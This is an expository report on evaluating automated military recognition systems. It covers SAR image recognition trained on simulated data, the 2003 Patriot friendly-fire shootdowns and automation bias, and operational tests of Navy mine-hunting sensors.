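In 2019, AFRL released the Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE). The public part has 1,345 pairs of chips, each with a measured chip from the MSTAR flights and a simulated chip of the same vehicle from the same direction. Five of the ten vehicles are also in the usual MSTAR experiment, including the T-72 and BMP-2. The other five are American, including the M1 and M60 tanks. The depression angles run from 14 to 17 degrees, and the headings cover only the range from 10 to 80 degrees out of a full 360. US government employees and contractors can get the complete dataset.

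*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, AFRL's overview, explains how the laboratory matched simulated images to real ones. Its engineers took CAD models from the MSTAR program, corrected their errors and rejected those with major parts missing. They then used photographs and notes from the flights to set each turret, hatch and piece of equipment in the position it had that day. They also copied the radar's settings and image-formation method. They wanted to remove avoidable differences so that researchers could study the ones that remained.

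AFRL set challenge problems that limit the measured data available for training. One allows a few measured chips of each vehicle, another allows measured chips of only some vehicles, and the hardest allows none. In the usual form of the hardest problem, a network trains on 806 simulated chips at 14 to 16 degrees and must identify the vehicles in 539 measured chips at 17 degrees.

AFRL's baseline was a DenseNet, a network designed for photographs. It was nearly perfect when trained on measured MSTAR images, but its accuracy fell sharply when it was trained only on simulated ones. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) reports results from a later study, *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021). A plain ResNet18 averaged 63.8 percent accuracy on the measured images. Adding noise to the images, randomly switching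 off parts of the network and softening the training labels raised this to 91.1 percent, and averaging several networks raised it to almost 95 percent.

### Preprocessing and random variation

Brightness in a radar image spans four or five powers of ten, far more than in an ordinary photograph. If software only scales a chip so that its brightest pixel is 1, most of the vehicle's pixels end up close to zero, and a few bright points dominate what the network learns. A small error in the CAD model can move or erase those points.

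*SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks* (Kreucher, 2023) tested more than thirty networks on SAMPLE with six kinds of preprocessing, training each combination 100 times. Three of the six only rescaled or shifted the brightness values, as is usual for photographs. A fourth kept the 5,000 brightest of each chip's 16,384 pixels and rescaled them. The fifth clipped extreme values, and the sixth, quantization, kept only the 400 brightest pixels and reduced them to six levels of brightness. Quantization did best overall, and clipping usually beat simple scaling. Networks designed for radar scored highest, but many designed for photographs did fairly well after quantization.

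Quantization probably also helps by removing most of the simulated ground. A tank's hull covers roughly 260 resolution cells, so most of the 400 brightest pixels should lie on the vehicle. *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment* (Scarnati and Lewis, 2019) had also combined quantization with clutter processing.

A logarithm is a gentler way to compress brightness. *Soft Segmented Randomization* uses

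$$I=\frac{\log_{10}(1+1000A)}{\log_{10}(1001)}$$

where $A$ is the pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel with 1 percent of the maximum brightness gets a value of 0.35 instead of 0.01.

That alone did not close the gap, so the researchers also varied the simulated ground. Their software fits three bell curves to the brightness values in each chip. Two of them mostly describe the ground and shadow, and the third mostly describes the vehicle. During training, the software randomly changes the averages of the first two by up to 60 percent and their spreads by up to 40 percent, leaves the third alone, and adds noise to the whole chip. These are the results for three of the eight networks in the study:

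| Simulated training images | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | AM-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 52.5% | 36.2% | 79.1% |
| With strong noise | 61.8% | 55.9% | 79.9% |
| With varied ground | 90.2% | 83.4% | 90.1% |
| With both | 94.7% | 93.0% | 94.4% |

The simulated ground in SAMPLE is smoother than the real field and differs from it in average brightness. A network trained on the unaltered images learns features of ground that never appears in the test. When the ground keeps changing during training, only the vehicle consistently predicts the label. The large gains suggest that most of the gap in SAMPLE came from the ground and the noise, and that the simulated vehicles were already good enough.

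*IRASNet* (2024) reports 97.4 percent on the same test. Its network learns to mark the vehicle and its shadow and suppresses features from everywhere else. A plain ResNet18 trained on the same varied images scored 96.3 percent, a difference of about six chips out of 539. The design helped more on a second test with all 1,345 pairs, where it scored 96.7 percent against 91.3. Three methods that removed the ground from the image itself scored 72 to 80 percent, perhaps because they also removed useful parts of the vehicle and shadow.

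### When the CAD model differs from the vehicle

The score of 97 percent without measured training images does not show that simulation would work as well for vehicles that no one has measured. AFRL's engineers had photographs of the vehicles in the test. They had also shifted the measured chips so that each vehicle sat exactly where it did in the matching simulated image. This alignment isn't possible in service, because the software doesn't yet know what the vehicle is and so has no matching image to use.

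In 2022, Camus and colleagues built a new test without this alignment and added chips of other T-72 and BMP-2 variants. The best method from Inkawhich's study had scored 91 percent on the original test, but none of the study's methods scored above 49 percent on the new one. Shifting the training images at random raised the best score to 66 percent, so alignment was a large part of the problem. The new test was still easier than real use, because most of the simulated training images came from CAD models that matched the measured vehicles.

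The team then built a harder version with CAD models from the internet, one for each of the ten MSTAR vehicles. The model of the truck was 40 centimeters too long and had no front winch. The bulldozer's blade was at the wrong height, and the log on the back of the ZSU air-defense vehicle was made of metal. The simulated images covered a full turn, including the directions in which large flat sides face the radar. The next table shows how accuracy on measured MSTAR images rose as the team added each technique:

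| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain ResNet18 | 23.5% |
| Add random shifts | 43.1% |
| Also vary the ground, noise, resolution and brightest points | 50.5% |
| Add adversarial training | 66.7% |
| Replace ResNet18 with a larger network | 73.4% |
| Average several networks and several shifted copies of each test chip | 75.3% |

Adversarial training alters each training image slightly in whatever way most increases the network's error, so that the network relies less on small details. In the first two rows, the simulated ground is about as bright as MSTAR's. With darker ground, those scores fell to 19.3 and 25.5 percent. Training on the simulated images went normally for all the methods that scored poorly, so a developer without measured images would have had no warning during training.

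By 2025, the team had improved its handling of echoes that fall between pixel centers. With the same internet models, training on MOCEM images gave 80.6 percent and training on Salsa images gave 86.4 percent. The two programs have similar physics, so the gap of almost six points shows how sensitive recognition is to a simulator's details. Training on both sets gave 87.9 percent, perhaps because their errors partly cancel, though the combined set was also twice as large. The 2026 paper reached 87 percent with Salsa alone by varying the ground and averaging five networks.

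These scores are below the usual 99 percent for training on measured MSTAR images, but the usual test uses the same vehicles on the same ground as the training images. In 2022 the team trained a network on measured images of one T-72 and tested it on the other two, and accuracy for that class fell from 93 to 72 percent. Training on simulated images gave 77 percent for the T-72. This doesn't show that simulation is better than measurement, because the two networks and training methods differed. One clear advantage of simulated training is that the network can't learn to identify vehicles by the ground around them if they all stand on the same kind of simulated ground.

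### Adding a few measured images

A small number of measured images can make up for much of a simulator's error. In *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*, Raeker, Hill and colleagues trained a network on SAMPLE's simulated chips, and it correctly identified 64.4 percent of measured MSTAR chips of the shared vehicles at 15 degrees. A network trained on only about 45 measured chips got 77.2 percent right. Training first on the simulated chips and then on those measured ones raised accuracy to 90.6 percent. In another experiment, training first on simulated images halved the number of measured images needed for the same accuracy.

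The benefit was much smaller when the simulated and measured images showed different vehicles. Raeker and colleagues trained a network first on simulated images of five vehicles, then on measured images of five others, and found that the simulated images helped only slightly in recognizing the second five. The network seems to learn mostly about particular vehicles from simulated images, and only a little about radar images in general.

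An armed force facing a new enemy tank would have measured images of older vehicles but only simulated images of the new one. The AFRL challenge problem that provides measured images of only some vehicles comes closest to this situation. Training on both kinds of image could create a shortcut like the one in Shaya's experiment with missing depression angles. If every measured training image shows an older vehicle, the classifier could learn to treat anything that makes an image look measured as evidence against the new tank. Testers should therefore score the vehicles it saw only in simulated images separately.

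The new tank may also be missing from the library altogether, a case the ten-way test leaves out. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, by Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, adds the remaining public MSTAR images to SAMPLE and proposes experiments with such unknown vehicles.

### Simulated images as test evidence

Training images don't have to be realistic. The most successful methods vary the ground and noise far beyond what one radar would record at one site. To validate a simulator for training, engineers can train a recognizer on its output, freeze the recognizer and test it on measured images. Those images must not be used to choose the noise level, the ground or the length of training. Camus and colleagues report a trial of this kind with a different radar and different targets. The team that made the simulated images and trained the networks never saw the test data, and the results were similar to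 those on MSTAR. Camus and colleagues concluded that measured images seem more useful for adjusting a simulator and checking the recognizer than for training it.

Simulated images must meet a higher standard when they are used for testing, because the recognizer has to fail on them about as often as on real ones, and under the same conditions. The 2026 Salsa paper gives a rare direct comparison. The researchers made simulated counterparts of all 3,203 MSTAR test chips, with nine different ground surfaces, and imitated the gap between simulation and reality by altering the images slightly to mislead the networks. Networks that scored about 87 percent on the measured chips averaged 93.6 percent on the simulated ones, so the simulated test showed only about half the real error rate. A stronger alteration would have lowered the simulated score, but without measured images no one could know how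 strong to make it.

The shared CAD models are one likely reason for the optimism. If the truck's winch is missing from both the training and test images, the test can't show how much its absence lowers accuracy on real images. Testing with a second simulator would help only with errors that the two simulators don't share, and MOCEM and Salsa share their basic physics.

Comparisons between simulated tests can be more reliable than the scores themselves. In the same study, networks trained on one type of ground lost an average of 3.7 points when the simulated test used another type. Results on measured images also varied by about four points depending on the choice of rough ground.

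Simulation is especially attractive for testing combinations of conditions. A full test of seven two-level factors requires 5,120 images per vehicle, which Salsa could produce in less than two minutes at about 0.02 seconds per image. Evaluators would still need to measure some of the combinations with a real radar, including a few where the simulator predicts no trouble, to check whether it predicts interactions correctly.

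Those checks require many images. Suppose a recognizer's true accuracy under one condition is about 90 percent, and the evaluator wants to know the simulator's error to within 2 percentage points. Simulated images cost almost nothing, so the measured ones limit the precision. With 95 percent confidence, the evaluator needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2\times 0.9\times 0.1\approx 860$$

independent measured images for that condition alone. MSTAR's usual test set averages only 320 per vehicle, and those are not independent.

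This check is impossible for a vehicle that no one has measured. The nearest substitute is to treat known vehicles as if they were new, simulating each from whatever public information exists and comparing the predicted accuracy with the measured accuracy. The spread of the errors matters as much as their average. In the 2025 study with both simulators, accuracy ranged from 76 percent for the T-72, which the network often mistook for a T-62, to 99 percent for the bulldozer. The overall figure of 88 percent would therefore be a poor forecast of accuracy on an eleventh vehicle, especially one that resembles a vehicle already in the library.

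## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: automatic classification among mostly friendly aircraft

Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defense against aircraft and missiles, uses software that follows objects on radar and classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a missile, mostly by how it flies. It does not recognize images, but like an image recognizer, it can meet conditions in use that its testing did not cover. This happened during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the software had to pick out a few Iraqi missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights. Twice, Patriot's displays showed an incoming missile where there was only a friendly aircraft, and Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

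### From a radar track to a launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van in which two operators watch screens. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. The system's target classes include tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range missiles that follow an arc to their targets, and anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's transmissions. Operators who see an anti-radiation missile symbol on the screen may therefore be the target themselves.

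The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF). An IFF ground station sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment doesn't reply either.

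The software displayed its conclusion to the operators as a symbol. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television reporter who traveled with a Patriot battalion, reports that operators could press a tab to check whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation on which these modes roughly match levels five and six. With that one-level increase, an operator who does nothing permits a launch instead of preventing it.

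Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the Scuds left too little time for manual control.

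### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq was descending through about 18,000 feet toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no reply, and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

A Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry identified eight contributory factors:

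| Factor | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. They should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. |
| Rules of engagement | The rules did too little to stop a crew from firing in self-defense at a misclassified friendly aircraft. |
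| Firing doctrine and training | The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training focused on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. |
| Communications | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion through a radio relay at another battery and lacked the wider picture. |
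| The battery's IFF | The Mode 4 equipment worked, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. |
| The aircraft's IFF | There is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF signal during its mission. The likeliest cause is a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. |
| Routes and airspace | The return procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were. |
| Instructions | The guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading. |

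A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch. The Mode 1 codes might have made no difference, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's IFF for the misidentification. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that the command's investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. This is compatible with the British findings, because a crew can follow bad rules correctly. But the IFF failure explains only why the Tornado did not identify itself as friendly. Patriot classified it as a missile because the classification criteria were broad.

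Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry put it at about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The difference matters because a crew could question the software's classification in a minute but hardly in ten seconds. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

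### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered crews to put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On April 2, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's findings. One battery reported a missile to the battalion command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery reported a missile heading for its position. Each report made the operators at both batteries and the command post more confident that the track was a missile.

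According to the Post, the command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. A passage from the findings in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* fits Hawley's version better. It states that the command post ordered the battery to "launch status" and that this broke the proper procedures. The standby rule was supposed to add a human decision before firing, but in automatic mode the order to get ready was enough to fire a missile.

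It is also uncertain what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference produced a false missile track, and that the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the missile. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, writes that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic trajectory, or "ghost track".

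If that happened here, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery shows a false missile on one flight in 1,000. Both would show one on the same flight once in a million flights if their errors were independent, but could do so on nearly one flight in 1,000 if the same interference caused both errors.

Unnamed Army sources told Riggs that the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the second battery. They also said that a third battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the other F/A-18 change to a missile on its screen. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time, so they examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down the first F/A-18 saw 15 missiles on its display at once. It had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display. According to Riggs,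 none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so no recording can confirm any of this.

### Why a rare error became likely

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, saw the number of friendly flights as a central problem. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days and had up to 62 Patriot fire units, 40 of them American. With 60 units, that makes 60 × 41,000 = 2.46 million possible pairings of a unit with a friendly flight. The board argued that with so many opportunities, even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

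If each pairing has probability $p$ of ending in a shootdown, and there are $N$ independent pairings, then

$$P(\text{at least one shootdown})=1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

| Chance of a shootdown per pairing | Expected shootdowns | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.025 | 2.4% |

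The count of pairings is rough, since many aircraft never came near most of the batteries. The pairings also aren't independent, because an aircraft with a dead transponder can't answer any battery it passes. But even if we count sorties instead, two shootdowns in 41,000 is one in 20,500, which is far too rare for an ordinary test to find. If testers had flown 500 friendly sorties past the batteries under the same conditions, they would have had a 2.4 percent chance of seeing even one such error. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was below one in 20,500 would take about 61,500 sorties without an error, more than the coalition flew in the campaign.

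A test in which every object is an incoming missile could not have measured this rate, because the software would have no friendly aircraft to misclassify. Such a test also prepares the crew for the wrong situation. The board noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq friendly sorties outnumbered the missiles it engaged by more than 4,000 to 1. In the initial operational test of the upgraded Patriot, testers had only one flight simulator and could exercise only one battery at a time, so the test could not reveal interference between batteries.

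A series of operational tests had nevertheless shown that the software misclassified tracks, according to Hawley, and Ding adds that one known risk was mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither fully corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. It assumed that operators would catch the errors, an assumption that was never tested. So the Army knew before the war that the software made such errors, but not how often they would occur in crowded friendly airspace or how often crews would stop them.

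In the weeks before the invasion, Riggs watched false missile tracks appear on screens in Kuwait, and soldiers said they had just come close to shooting down an F/A-18. The Army later acknowledged in an internal report that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war and that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. A trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, couldn't reproduce the tracks, so crews couldn't practice telling them from real ones.

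### Why crews trusted the display

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out why operators had believed the system so readily. Hawley's team called the problem automation bias, meaning unwarranted reliance on an automatic system. They traced it to the Army's confidence in Patriot after the 1991 war. The Army had then reduced its crews' experience and training. The remaining training relied on routine drills, and the Army's board of inquiry criticized it for neglecting judgment.

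Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone has the power to stop it. Watching for a rare error is also difficult in itself. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper and so had a stake in the diagnosis. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Ding is less convinced that better crews would have made much difference, because operators had so little time to overrule the system and so little information to go on. The case of the second F/A-18 supports both views, because the officers of the battery that spared it doubted the symbol and also had time to check it.

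Telling crews to be more skeptical would not have been enough, because too much doubt can let a real missile through. To decide how far to trust a missile symbol, a crew needs to know how often those symbols are correct in airspace like theirs, and tests against missiles can't measure that.

### The case for Patriot

Patriot also did what the Army had deployed it to do, engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, who had feared chemical warheads. Crews did not fire at six other missiles because of where they were going to land, a Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level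 of automation is necessary against a mass attack, which could overwhelm human operators.

This defense is sound for Patriot's handling of ballistic missiles but weak for its handling of anti-radiation missiles. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, counts 11 engagements by US units. Ten were against supposed ballistic missiles, nine of them real. The other was against a supposed anti-radiation missile that was actually the Tornado. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would therefore not have prevented any of the nine intercepts, although they could be dangerous against an enemy that has many such weapons.

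Two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Ding gives 25 percent by adding a third incident, in which a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery and damaged it after its radar locked on to the jet. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in about 0.005 percent of friendly sorties. That rate would matter most to a pilot, but an operator deciding whether to believe a missile symbol should consider the 18 percent.

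Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, offered another defense when he told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado. Several things did have to go wrong together, but that description makes the accident sound less likely than it was. Suppose five safeguards each fail on one flight in ten. All five fail together once in 100,000 flights if they fail independently, but once in ten if four are already down when the flight begins.

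The Tornado was closer to the second case. The broad criteria, the rules, the training, and the lack of communications equipment and codes all predated its flight. The aircraft's IFF fault was new, but the Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies a theory by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. She argues that major accidents happen because systems drift toward higher risk over time, not because of chance coincidences, and that a system's owners can detect the drift before an accident.

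### What the Army and its allies changed

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission first, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, though no more Iraqi missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement and eliminates the standby workaround. It also increased oversight of launch decisions and began teaching crews to question the software's classifications. Hawley, in *Controlling armed robots*, describes the Army as slowly backing away from the fully automatic mode. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that British aircraft have their IFF checked with a control authority after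 every takeoff and have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted a repaired Mode 4, safe return corridors, better links between air defense systems and more control for operators.

Training changed less. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, when the Army tested software it had written to fix the problems of 2003. A decade later they were still occurring in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced something they had not trained for.

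## Navy mine-hunting sensors in operational tests

Sailors hunting mines usually have time to check a suspicious object, whereas a Patriot crew has at most a minute or so to decide about a suspected missile. But every check delays the ships waiting to pass. The US Navy has developed three sensors to speed up this work: the AN/AQS-20 towed sonar, the Airborne Laser Mine Detection System (ALMDS), and Coastal Battlefield Reconnaissance and Analysis (COBRA), a camera system for beaches. Most of the public evidence on how well they work comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses weapons independently of the services that buy them.

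### The task and who does it

Mine hunting has four steps. A sensor detects an object, and software or an operator classifies it as mine-like or harmless. An operator then inspects it more closely to identify it and, if it is a mine, neutralizes it. The three sensors cover the first two steps and report where the object is. The Navy uses the Airborne Mine Neutralization System (AMNS) for the last two. A helicopter lowers a launcher into the water, and an operator uses a fiber-optic cable to guide a small expendable vehicle, called a neutralizer, to the object.

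People do much of the recognition, as DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)* and DOT&E's *Coastal Battlefield Reconnaissance and Analysis (COBRA) System* make clear:

| Sensor | Looks for | What the equipment does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQS-20C sonar, towed by an unmanned boat | Moored mines and mines on the seabed | Scans and records along planned tracks | Analyze the recordings after the boat returns |
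| ALMDS laser, on an MH-60S helicopter | Mines near the surface | Makes laser images of objects in the water | Detect and classify mines together with the system |
| COBRA camera, on an MQ-8B drone helicopter | Unburied mines and obstacles on beaches in daylight | Takes and stores images in several wavelength bands | Analyze the images after landing |

The Navy has long wanted to automate more of its mine hunting. *Developmental and operational testing of the COBRA system for coastal minefield detection*, a 1996 paper, describes an early version meant to find minefields automatically. In COBRA's 2017 operational test, sailors still had to analyze the images after each flight. Navy STP's *Cobra Automatic Obstacle Detection (AOD)* describes later software that detects obstacles automatically. DOT&E's published findings on ALMDS do not separate the operator's errors from the system's, so they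 cannot show how well an algorithm performed.

Four measures matter most:

- The probability of detection and classification is the share of mines present that the system both detects and labels as mine-like. If it detects 90 percent and correctly labels 90 percent of those, the result is 81 percent.
- The false classification density is the number of harmless objects labeled as mine-like per unit of area.
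- Localization error is the error in an object's reported position and depth. A large one makes the object hard to find again. Depth also determines which weapon can reach a mine, because AMNS has safety interlocks that keep it from attacking mines close to the surface, where the blast could hit the helicopter.
- The sustained area coverage rate is how fast the ship can clear an area over a long period, including time lost to false contacts and repairs.

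A low detection rate is especially dangerous if commanders don't know about it. Suppose 20 mines lie in a channel and the Navy's planning software uses a detection rate of 90 percent for a sensor that really finds 70 percent. The crew finds 14, the software calculates that there were about 16 to begin with, and the commander expects one or two to remain when there are actually six. The fiscal 2015 edition of DOT&E's *MH-60S* warned of this kind of underestimate with ALMDS.

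### What false contacts cost

DOT&E publishes no false classification densities for these sensors, but its AMNS data are enough to estimate the launches and flight time spent on a false contact. DOT&E's *MH-60S* for fiscal 2016 reports that 65 percent of neutralizers worked as designed on average, so checking one contact takes about 1/0.65 = 1.54 launches. The helicopter flew 5.9 hours for every seven launches, or 0.84 hours per launch, and the combined system had one serious failure every 5.9 hours.

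Suppose a ship must clear an area of $A$ square nautical miles containing $M$ mines, all at depths that AMNS can reach. If the sensor finds a share $P$ of the mines and reports $F$ false contacts per square nautical mile, the flight time needed to check everything is

$$T=\frac{MP+FA}{0.65}\times 0.84\text{ hours}$$

For an area of 10 square nautical miles with 10 mines, of which the sensor finds 8, this gives:

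| False contacts per square nautical mile | Contacts to check | Neutralizer launches | Flight hours | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 28 | 43 | 36 | 6 |
| 10 | 108 | 166 | 140 | 24 |

In the last row, 130 of the 140 flight hours go to harmless objects, and two of the ten mines remain in the water. For comparison, the Navy's two helicopters flew a total of 141 hours during a 132-day technical evaluation in 2015.

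With ALMDS, the Navy tried to avoid these problems by searching the same water several times and passing on fewer false contacts. DOT&E's *MH-60S* for fiscal 2014 notes that the repeated searches also slow the mission, though Navy modeling suggested they were quicker than checking every false contact.

How much extra passes help depends on what causes the false contacts. DOT&E does not describe the Navy's rule for combining passes, so suppose a crew makes three and keeps only contacts that appear at least twice. If a spot that can produce a false contact does so with probability $q$ on each pass, the number left, as a fraction of the number from a single pass, is

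$$\frac{3q^2-2q^3}{q}=3q-2q^2$$

For brief reflections from waves, $q$ might be 0.05, and 100 false contacts would fall to about 15. For fishing floats, $q$ might be 0.9, and 100 false contacts would rise to 108 because the extra passes pick up floats that the first one missed. Repetition also doesn't help with every missed mine, since a laser that can't reach a deep mine will miss it on all three passes.

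### ALMDS and the condition of the water

The Navy's operational testers flew ALMDS from shore in 2012. DOT&E's *MH-60S* for fiscal 2013 reports that the system fell short on search speed, detection depth, the share of mines it found and false classifications. The team had to replace the system four times to complete 16 missions. A test in late 2014 gave similar results aboard the USS Independence, a Littoral Combat Ship (LCS), the type of small warship meant to carry the Navy's new mine-hunting equipment.

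ALMDS did better in the 2015 technical evaluation, when crews searched with it for 33 hours. It met the detection requirements, and extra passes reduced false classifications to the Navy's limit but added search and identification time. Conditions in that test were favorable, however. DOT&E concluded that, across all conditions, ALMDS still fell short of the required average probability of detection and classification, and of the minimum in some depth bands. The Navy had already reduced the maximum depth at which ALMDS had to work.

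A laser's dependence on clear water is easy to see from the physics. Light fades on the way down and again on the way back, so the signal from an object at depth $z$ is roughly proportional to

$$e^{-2kz}$$

where $k$ measures how quickly the water weakens the light. At 10 meters, about 14 percent survives the round trip if $k$ is 0.1 per meter, but only 0.25 percent if $k$ is 0.3. A good result in clear water therefore says little about murky water. DOT&E's public reports distinguish only between favorable and less favorable conditions, with no detection rates by clarity or sea state, and further detail is in a classified report from June 2016. Areté's *Airborne Laser Mine Detection System* (2026), a product sheet from the company that makes the receivers, advertises a high probability of detection and few false alarms in both shallow and deep water. It's hard to square the unqualified claim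 with DOT&E's findings.

The reliability figures also looked better than the evidence justified. After an engineering fix, the pods that hold the laser had one serious failure in 74.4 hours, compared with a requirement of no more than one in 25. But if failures occur at a constant rate, pods that averaged one every 16 hours would still have at most one failure in 5 percent of tests this long. DOT&E was cautious because each pod had run for less than 20 hours since the contractor had prepared it for the test.

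Testers in the United States kept spare pods nearby and counted the system as available if at least one worked. When the Navy tracked individual pods deployed with its Fifth Fleet in the Middle East in 2014, they were available 62 percent of the time, below the required 80 percent. Those pods lacked the fix, but an analysis found that it would not have prevented several of the failures that caused long delays. Broken pods had to go to Florida for repair.

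### The sonar and the seabed

The sonar's performance depended heavily on the seabed. DOT&E's *AN/WLD-1(V)1 RMS*, a report from around 2008, found that a proficient crew could detect and classify moored mines in deep water. In shallower minefields, detection worked when the bottom was smooth and uncluttered, but less well otherwise. Rocks and debris can return echoes much like a mine's. An early requirements document for the sonar and its towing vehicle had set no limit on false classifications, so the system could have passed while misclassifying far too many rocks as mines.

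In a 2011 operational assessment, an earlier version of the sonar, the AQS-20A, exceeded the limit on depth error in every mode and the limit on false classifications in two of three search modes, according to DOT&E's *MH-60S* for fiscal 2012. The assessment also found that the helicopter lacked the power to tow the sonar safely in the required conditions, and the Navy canceled helicopter towing.

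The Navy nevertheless hoped that the sonar's other carrier, an unmanned vehicle, would make up for ALMDS's shortfalls. DOT&E told the Navy to test that idea, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on the TEMP for LCS Seaframes and Mission Modules*. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E found that the sonar, the AQS-20A, still did not meet all its own requirements.

The vehicle had worse problems. Defense Daily's *Testing Of Littoral Ship's Mine Hunting System Unrealistic, Pentagon Office Says* reported DOT&E's finding that unrealistic tests by the Navy and the contractor had overstated its reliability. DOT&E also called the Navy's claims of improving reliability "demonstrably incorrect". The Navy gave up on the combined system after about two decades of development. An earlier DOT&E annual report had found that reliability across military programs was typically two to four times worse in operational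 tests than in developmental ones.

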